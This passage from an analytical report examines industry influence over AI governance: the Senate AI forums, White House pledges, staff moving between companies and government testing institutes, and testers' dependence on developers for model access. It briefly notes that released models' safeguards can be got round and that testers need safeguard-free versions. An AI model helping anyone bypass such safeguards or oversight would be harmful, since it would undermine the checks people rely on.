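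Researchers objected mainly to the guest list. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told The Daily Beast that "we don't let the fox design the henhouse". Six weeks later he attended the second forum, where he heard several business guests ask for rules. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, who attended the fourth, told Miller that she had been unhappy with the balance of the first and was glad that later ones were more varied. Her complaint about the first still mattered because that forum was the most visible.

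The organisers had three answers. First, Schumer described the discussions at the opening forum as "candid, unvarnished, direct" in Senate Democrats' *Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*. Second, he presented the series as a way to speed up the committees' work, and Axios, in *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), expected the substantive work to remain with the committees. Third, senators learned from the forum. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican who had expected a "nothingburger", said afterwards that she had learned a lot.

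Candour at the forums is hard to check from outside, and it had drawbacks. Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of time at the fourth forum, partly because the format let people speak more freely than at a hearing. Sixteen people shared two hours at that session, and some felt rushed. Dominique Harrison of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies said there wasn't enough time for her to raise her hand again. Schumer's office published guests' written statements, for example in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but these contain what guests had prepared to argue. We depend on what people told reporters for the senators' reactions.

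At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each guest thirty seconds to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had also testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee, noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Guests also discussed whether companies such as OpenAI raised alarms about AI to get rules that would shut out competitors, and several told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea. At the ninth forum, Schumer referred to China eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks and put his first questions to Schmidt, who asked for more government money for military AI. The only guests there to disagree came from two civil liberties groups and one union.

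### The roadmap of May 2024

After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. On 15 May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the roadmap. It made requests to committees but did not include a bill. The largest request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on civilian AI research. The hosts also wanted a national privacy law, protection for elections against AI fakes, action on sexual images shared without consent, and a framework for deciding when to require evaluation of a model before release. The AI Now Institute and other advocacy groups responded with a "shadow report" arguing that the hosts had put industry's priorities first.

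Little of the roadmap became law. Congress never approved the $32 billion, and it had not passed a national privacy law by the end of 2025. The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections on the day the roadmap came out, but the full Senate never passed them. For evaluation before release, the nearest equivalent is a scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The scheme is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

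The clearest match with the roadmap is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them. The roadmap had supported legislation of this kind, but the Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not among the hosts, and Cruz took up the issue after a case involving schoolgirls in Texas. Defence acts have also included AI provisions that resemble parts of the roadmap, though the armed services committees write such provisions every year. The hosts had themselves promoted one of these, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in the Pentagon's AI models, but it became law in December 2023, before the roadmap existed.

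Congress's inaction suggests that the forums were not where decisions were made, since Schumer, who ran them, controlled the Senate's schedule. Critics might reply that the companies wanted inaction. But every guest at the first forum raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI, and Congress has often failed to pass technology laws when no closed meetings were involved. The forums gave companies good access to senators and perhaps some influence over how senators thought about AI, but there is only weak evidence that they gave companies control.

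The House has tried a more mixed format. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", with executives of AI firms, academics and people who use AI in large companies. The account published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min describes members questioning the guests freely. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might be engineering "our own destruction". Spencer Overton, a law professor, reminded members that voters looked to them, not to companies, for protection. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, attended both the roundtable and Schumer's third forum. The meeting was quieter than a hearing, but the press quoted its participants by name.

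### Pledges at the White House

White House meetings produce results more directly, because companies can sign a promise on the spot without waiting for Congress. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, the day before Schumer's first forum. The Verge, in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, named them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which replaced nothing and created no new authority.

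| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven, then eight more in September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Origin of the text | The White House, in negotiation with the companies | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and officials |
| Main promises | Testing before release, sharing information on risks, protecting models from theft, marking AI-made content | Four layers of controls and audits |
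| Enforcement | None | None |

Five of the Accord's six companies had signed commitments under Biden in 2023. The sixth, Elon Musk's xAI, launched in the same month as the first commitments and now belongs to SpaceX. Much the same companies therefore dealt with two presidents of different parties, as we would expect in a closed subsystem. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Lisa Su of AMD and two Palantir executives also attended without signing, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

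The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and use, and stop them from hacking or accessing systems they should not. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes problems. The third is an independent outside auditor that also checks whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor. Audit findings go to the company's own directors, and no layer involves sending them to the government or the public.

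Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the text to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent a draft to the other executives. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Unlike in 2023, when officials asked companies for promises, the president was signing a document that a regulated industry had largely written for itself. All these accounts rely on anonymous sources, though they agree on the main points.

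This is weaker evidence of control over government than it might seem. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and AP noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies were already taking some of its measures or had already promised them. The companies chose their own commitments, but showing that they decided public policy would require evidence that the Accord took the place of something stricter.

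In the summer of 2026 White House officials were considering an independent body to test advanced models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed it in a July essay and briefed officials on it. He modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. Officials previewed the plan to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August, and on 17 August Trump called Zuckerberg. According to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3 in *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a senior official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said he asked only that the body's appointees share Trump's light-touch approach.

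Six weeks later the companies signed a text that included no such body. The sequence suggests influence, but The News International, in *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), reported in early September that the proposal had survived the call, and nothing public shows that the Accord ended it. Google's most prominent scientist backed one plan and Meta's chief executive disliked it, but the choice was narrow. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that industry would run either model under consideration. The companies argued with each other in calls and briefings that smaller firms and outside groups could not join.

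The government's review scheme was also hard to see from outside. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rules stayed unpublished. In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to release them, arguing that Congress needed the full framework to write its own safeguards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The unpublished rules are stronger evidence of closure than any guest list, because senators could at least read the statements from Schumer's forums, while a legislator trying to write a law had to ask for the text of the existing policy.

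The administration followed up on the Accord on 3 December 2026, when members of the AI task force Trump had created in October met the six signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the dates are 31 December for forming the internal teams, hiring the auditors and announcing a process for the controls, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. This was progress, since Stan had noted that the original page contained no timeline, but only the signatories met the officials, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

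Outsiders can also influence AI governance through investigations, lawsuits and legislation. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The Accord's signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put several of the Accord's principles into law.

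## Staff who move between the companies and government testing institutes

Staff moves can tie AI companies and officials together more firmly than invitations to White House meetings, which last a few hours. A researcher who leaves a company for a government institute may spend years testing that company's products. Such moves also leave dated public records, although these are harder to interpret than to collect.

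### How moves could bind a group

People who have trained at the same few companies share a vocabulary and tend to worry about the same things. Even without intending to, a former company researcher who designs a government test will probably look first for the dangers that company researchers discuss, such as help with biological weapons, and may never think of the ones a labour lawyer would raise.

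An official who hopes to work for a company one day has a reason to avoid offending it. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. No one has shown the same for AI testing, where there are far fewer decisions to study.

Personal trust can also take the place of formal procedure. When Amazon had safety concerns about Anthropic's models in June 2026, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that people in the private sector trusted him. Bessent came from finance and had never worked for an AI company, so this kind of trust can form without staff moving between AI companies and government. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traces an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and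 the Pentagon partly to dislike between the negotiators.

A simple explanation for these moves is that few people have the skills to test frontier models. Those who do it well have often helped build one, and only a handful of companies build them. If a skills shortage is the cause, people should move mainly between technical jobs. If companies are also hiring people for their influence, or placing staff where they will have it, we should see many moves into jobs that need no rare technical skill, such as policy, sales to government and political advice.

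### The American institute

Elizabeth Kelly came from the White House economic policy staff in February 2024 to be the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. That April the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, then founded a non-profit that studied how to test models for dangerous abilities. Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office, and later joined Anthropic.

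The table gives the careers of four people who have led the institute or were about to.

| Name | Period | Came from | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic staff | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | April 2026, for a few days | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Removed |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Government science posts | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | From July 2026 | Purdue University | Also runs the institute's parent agency |

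Burns was the only one of the four to come directly from a frontier company. At OpenAI he had studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. That is close to the institute's central problem, so the skills explanation fits his selection well. Accounts of his removal differ. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that he started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday because of his time at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said that Burns had given up Anthropic stock. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still completing his hiring paperwork when the Commerce Department chose someone else.

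Either way, his link to Anthropic seems to have counted against him. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Defense Secretary had called it a "supply chain risk". Commerce officials were willing to recruit from the small circle of company researchers, but the White House overruled them. This looks more like presidential control than a closed subsystem protecting its members.

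His replacement, Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) also lists posts at the Office of Naval Research and at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, but none at an AI company. Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), though its April statement had presented him as the next director and mentioned no time limit. Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

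It had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then the institute had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had lost more staff. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover forty people and leave nothing for computers. Low pay and frequent changes of leadership would push good researchers towards the companies even if no company were trying to win favour.

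Control of the institute was also moving toward the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of 12 October that three senior institute officials would transfer there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Associated Press, citing two former officials, said institute staff informally reported to a White House office. Critics fear that closeness to the president will let politics shape the institute's findings, while others think it might bring the institute more money.

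### The British institute

Britain recruited more openly from the companies. In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that became UK AISI, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models). Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, joined that year and became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, became a research director in early 2024.

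All three kept their posts when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and in 2025 the new prime minister also made Leung his AI adviser. A closed subsystem should show this kind of continuity, but so should any British public body with a small specialist staff, because British ministers replace far fewer officials than American presidents do.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, moved the other way, taking advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Britain's watchdog on such appointments told him not to lobby the government for the companies until two years after he left office. That rule limits direct approaches to officials but cannot stop the companies from learning from him how ministers think.

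### White House advisers and their waivers

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, came on loan from Georgetown University under a law that lets academics work in government while their university still employs them. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* argued that such loans give wealthy donors a larger voice. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He noted that Trump had used the same law.

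Trump turned first to investors. David Sacks, a founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, formerly of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, became senior AI policy adviser. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days' work in a year. The office of Massachusetts Democratic Senator Warren (2025) published a letter questioning whether he had passed the limit and noting that only this status had let him keep working for Craft Ventures for pay.

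Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances. The person who appointed an official can sign a waiver after deciding that the financial interest is too small to affect the official's work. The White House gave Sacks a waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes a passage that covers "particular matters of general applicability" in the cryptocurrency industry. The phrase covers decisions about a whole industry, such as a new rule, but not those about one named company, such as a contract. A later waiver covered AI.

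Michigan Public (2025) carried a report that Sacks had sold some technology holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website made the narrower complaint that the public could not check the March waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. Hogarth and Sacks both gave up stakes in companies that build the largest models, so the American arrangement was looser mainly in letting Sacks keep other investments tied to AI.

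Sacks kept holdings across much of the industry he was helping to govern. While in office he negotiated a deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 American AI chips, and helped to open chip sales to China, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. The group also reports that when Sacks resigned in March 2026 he became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, where 12 of the 13 members are industry executives or investors with large interests in AI. Trump has since asked this council for a report on AI's risks. The council can only advise, but a panel chosen largely from industry will be describing those risks to him.

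Krishnan left at the end of June, as Reuters had reported he would (*White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*, 2026). In October Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). They are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Only Kupor came straight from a large AI investor, Andreessen Horowitz, where he was a managing partner. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on the science council, according to the left-wing news site Common Dreams.

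Staff also move from the White House to the companies. Dean Ball, who helped shape Trump's early AI policy, joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). His work there covers OpenAI's own governance and its views on frontier AI policy. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year after they leave, but it does not stop them from privately advising an employer on how to approach that department.

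### A count of one administration's officials

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) identifies more than 100 senior Biden officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. Researchers checked career histories against professional biographies and government records. The project's companion article, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir.

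These are large numbers for companies as young as OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the first three companies together account for 45 people, fewer than half of the total. The project also counts chip makers, defence contractors, consultancies, lobbying groups and investment firms as part of the industry. Many of the named hires would fit poorly with the simplest skills explanation. Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, heads Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies. Companies seem to want people who know how government works and buys. That knowledge is also a skill, but its value depends heavily on contacts.

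This count can't show whether AI companies attract unusually many officials, because the researchers looked only for people who had gone to AI companies. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so 100 departures would be about one in forty, and the tracker also includes some career officials. It covers only one administration and only moves from government to AI companies. The group wants the next Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, which may explain why it began with them but doesn't make its figures wrong.

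A better count would begin with everyone who has held a senior or technical post at CAISI, UK AISI or the White House technology office since 2023, and record where each came from and went. It would compare their moves with those of staff at similar bodies, such as other federal laboratories, and with where qualified people generally work. If four in five people able to test frontier models work for AI companies, an institute that hires four in five of its testers from those companies is only reflecting the available pool. Researchers would then need to check whether former employees judge their old company's models more leniently. That has become harder in the United States, where CAISI stopped publishing its reports on models in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

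### When former insiders cross the companies

Some people with industry backgrounds have plainly acted against an AI company's wishes. In the best-known case, Sacks publicly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture and of trying to force politically biased AI on the public, according to 404 Media. He has also called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. As an investor with hundreds of stakes in smaller technology firms, he has good reason to dislike rules that only the largest companies can afford to meet. His attacks show that the frontier companies did not control him, but they don't show whether he favoured the industry's other firms.

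UK AISI is a cleaner test, since Leung and Irving had sold nothing to the market they were judging. In May 2024 the institute reported that users could easily get round the safeguards of all five leading models it had tested, a finding no company would have welcomed. But it withheld the models' names, so no single company had to answer for the result. It is hard to say whether the testers' backgrounds or their need for the companies' cooperation explains that choice.

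The change of president in 2025 affected American staff much more than anything the companies did. Kelly left within weeks, Buchanan's term ended, and former Biden officials joined companies in large numbers. Because they stayed in the field, they might look like a closed group from outside, but their contacts were now in the party out of power. Anthropic, which had hired 14 of them, was also paying Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to Trump, to lobby for it in Washington.

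## Officials' dependence on the companies for models and evidence

An institute that had never hired anyone from an AI company would still need the companies' cooperation. Most of the leading American models are stored on computers that their developers control, along with the records of how the models behaved in training. Officials who want to know what a new model can do before its release have to ask the company that built it.

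### From the model to the report

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone without the file can only send the model questions through a service that somebody else runs. A government that wants to examine an unreleased model therefore needs the developer's cooperation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, can test a car without the maker's cooperation because cars are on sale. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story, describes how the agency puts crash-test dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls and shares the data with the public.

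The company also tests the model first and chooses which results to pass on. The think tank IFP, which wants a larger CAISI, writes that companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret because they compete with each other, and that briefings for policymakers are rare and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 legal paper, argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that in AI these are often dominant companies with a stake in the answer.

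The government's next step is to request access, and the company then has considerable influence over the terms. It sets the release date, which largely determines how long testers have. It also supplies the version they test. Released models come with safeguards, such as trained refusals and separate filters that block dangerous requests. If a tester asks a safeguarded model to help attack a power station and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked once, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. To find that out reliably, the tester needs a version with the safeguards removed, and for a closed model only the company can provide one.

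Finally, the institute reports its findings to the company, to other agencies or to the public. A tester that embarrasses a company in public may worry about getting the next model late, or not at all. This worry would be hard to document, since no company would need to make a threat. In 2024, UK AISI chose not to name the models whose safeguards it broke. It may have had this worry, or it may have wanted to avoid helping attackers.

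One agency may have access to a model while another does not. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other critical systems, still could not use Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. The model's skill at cyberattacks had alarmed officials in Washington.

### What the testing agreements provide

The American agreements began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and do joint research with the companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports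 that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated theirs to match the Trump administration's AI plan. It concludes that every major American laboratory now takes part, but its list of five omits Meta.

According to NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The announcement describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary and mentions no minimum testing period, no duty to publish and no power to hold back a release. As far as the announcement shows, a company could deliver a model late or ignore the findings without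 breaking any rule.

UK AISI also relies on companies being willing to take part, because it cannot block a release. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with it at the same time, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. UK AISI's much larger budget lets it make better use of a model once it has one.

CAISI's publications give some idea of how much companies' consent matters. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), a June letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd, cites CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026. The institute's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released on 16 June. Both companies publish their models' weights,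 so CAISI could test them without an agreement and had no partnership to lose by criticising them. By contrast, the May announcement gave no results for the unreleased models it mentioned. Fear of losing access is only one possible explanation, because CAISI also has instructions to assess rival countries' systems, and few people in Washington object to a bad report on a Chinese model.

The clearest case of suppression came from the White House. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June 2026 to take down the May announcement and to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared later, so the halt was either temporary or incomplete. Budd asked the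 White House to let CAISI publish where possible, and noted that the order allowed the director of the National Security Agency to decide when to share test results with developers and researchers.

OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's power. The company may have valued independent testing. It may also have preferred a civilian tester it knew well to security agencies that could slow its releases. Analysts quoted in the same report attributed that concern to AI companies generally. Either way, the episode doesn't fit the idea that companies want weak government testers. David Sacks, then outside the White House but still advising it, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment.

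Secrecy has also made it harder to say who may delay or refuse a test. The White House's unpublished testing rules might settle that. When officials finished the rules in August, they did not disclose even the measures testers would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

The choice of what to test also matters, because an institute with perfect access to a model could still learn nothing about discrimination if it didn't test for it. Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society attended the November 2023 workshop that began the American institute's work. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* (2025), she recalls asking that all of the working groups consider problems such as discrimination. Instead, the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and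 security. She thinks CAISI's later role as "industry's primary point of contact" leaves less room for academics and campaigners.

### Money and staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. IFP estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, counting half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund spread over two years. IFP also puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so even the larger sum would cover only about forty people.

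IFP estimates that the tasks the administration has given CAISI would cost $84 million a year to do fully and $26 million to do minimally. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, before it knew about Mythos. In the summer of 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew his amendment because he thought it was too early to know what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have voted for it. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the institute more money, according to La Nación.

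A larger budget would reduce only part of the dependence. CAISI could hire more people who know which questions to ask and check companies' claims with its own experiments, but it still would not own the models. Even IFP's $84 million version of the budget includes less than $6 million a year for computing, too little to build a frontier model for comparison. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of CAISI's activities, such as fellowships and joint projects. This would bring in money despite a tight federal budget, but CAISI would then rely on some of the same companies for both models and money.

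### What experts said about industry influence

Testing is only one way companies can shape what officials know. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, who were congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and campaigners. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

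| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems, measures and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or sharing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical expertise or social standing | 7 |
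| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and other favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can check | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying a process from inside it | 1 |

Several examples of information management concern the gap between what companies and officials know, which testing agreements are meant to narrow. Interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that firms said little about their training data. Some also worried about arguing on technical grounds, and one expert compared debating companies on engineering details to debating the military with the military's own statistics. Officials need those details, but the company usually has more of them, and people with non-technical objections can drop out of a technical discussion.

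Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it produces policy that goes against the public interest. Persuading officials to adopt a good rule therefore isn't capture, and neither is weak policy that industry didn't cause. They consider some industry involvement desirable because it helps regulators understand what they are regulating. Most of their interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were concerned about the amount of industry influence.

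Interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about whether a given policy served the public. Most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, though this was a common accusation in public debate at the time.

The counts are best read as a record of what informed outsiders suspected. Wei and colleagues supplied the list of channels, so a channel's score partly reflects how easily people recognised it. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, which probably made the interviewees more candid but left out the companies' account. The interviews took place before the first American testing agreements, when CAISI's predecessor was only a few months old. The interviews are useful evidence about possible channels but much weaker evidence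 about how often any of them changed a decision.

### What companies put in writing

If companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, some of it should appear in public comments. American agencies normally have to invite written comments before they adopt a rule, and they often do so when they are only gathering information. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 federal requests connected with AI that had each led to some government response. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of 13,698. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

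The main comparison holds length constant because longer comments tend to contain more citations. A ratio of 2 means twice as many citations as a business comment of the same length.

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 |
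| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 |

The model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length, so a university comment of the same length would have nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else can.

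More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but only 38 of them made 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade groups. About 16 per cent of the research works that businesses cited were their own, against 40 per cent for universities, although the study's discussion says at one point that business commenters refer to their own research most often. Businesses stood out in that nearly two-thirds of their citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not been through peer review.

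This is good evidence about one public channel, but it leaves most of the dependence untested. A company's advantage comes from unpublished information, and a sentence such as "our internal tests found no serious risk" contains no citation to count. Pre-deployment testing has no public comment file. Some industry evidence also reaches agencies through trade associations, which the study counts separately and which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The 40 requests cover AI in general, so most of the businesses that answered may not have been frontier developers.

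Counting evidence also doesn't show whether anyone acted on it. Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effect, because many of the requests never led to a regulation. The studies they review from other fields found that agencies respond more to well-resourced commenters, especially businesses. Another study, covering 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Universities may therefore supply most of the citations but have little influence on the result. Still, the count weakens any simple claim that officials hear only from companies, since anyone can file a comment and the better-documented ones came from elsewhere.

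### When the companies need the government

The companies also depend on officials. Federal agencies have information about biological, chemical and cyber weapons that companies cannot lawfully obtain themselves, so a company needs their cooperation to find out whether its model could help build such weapons. Government intelligence about foreign hackers helps companies trying to prevent the theft of their models. Official testing also has commercial value. When Microsoft signed its agreement, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called such testing essential to building trust.

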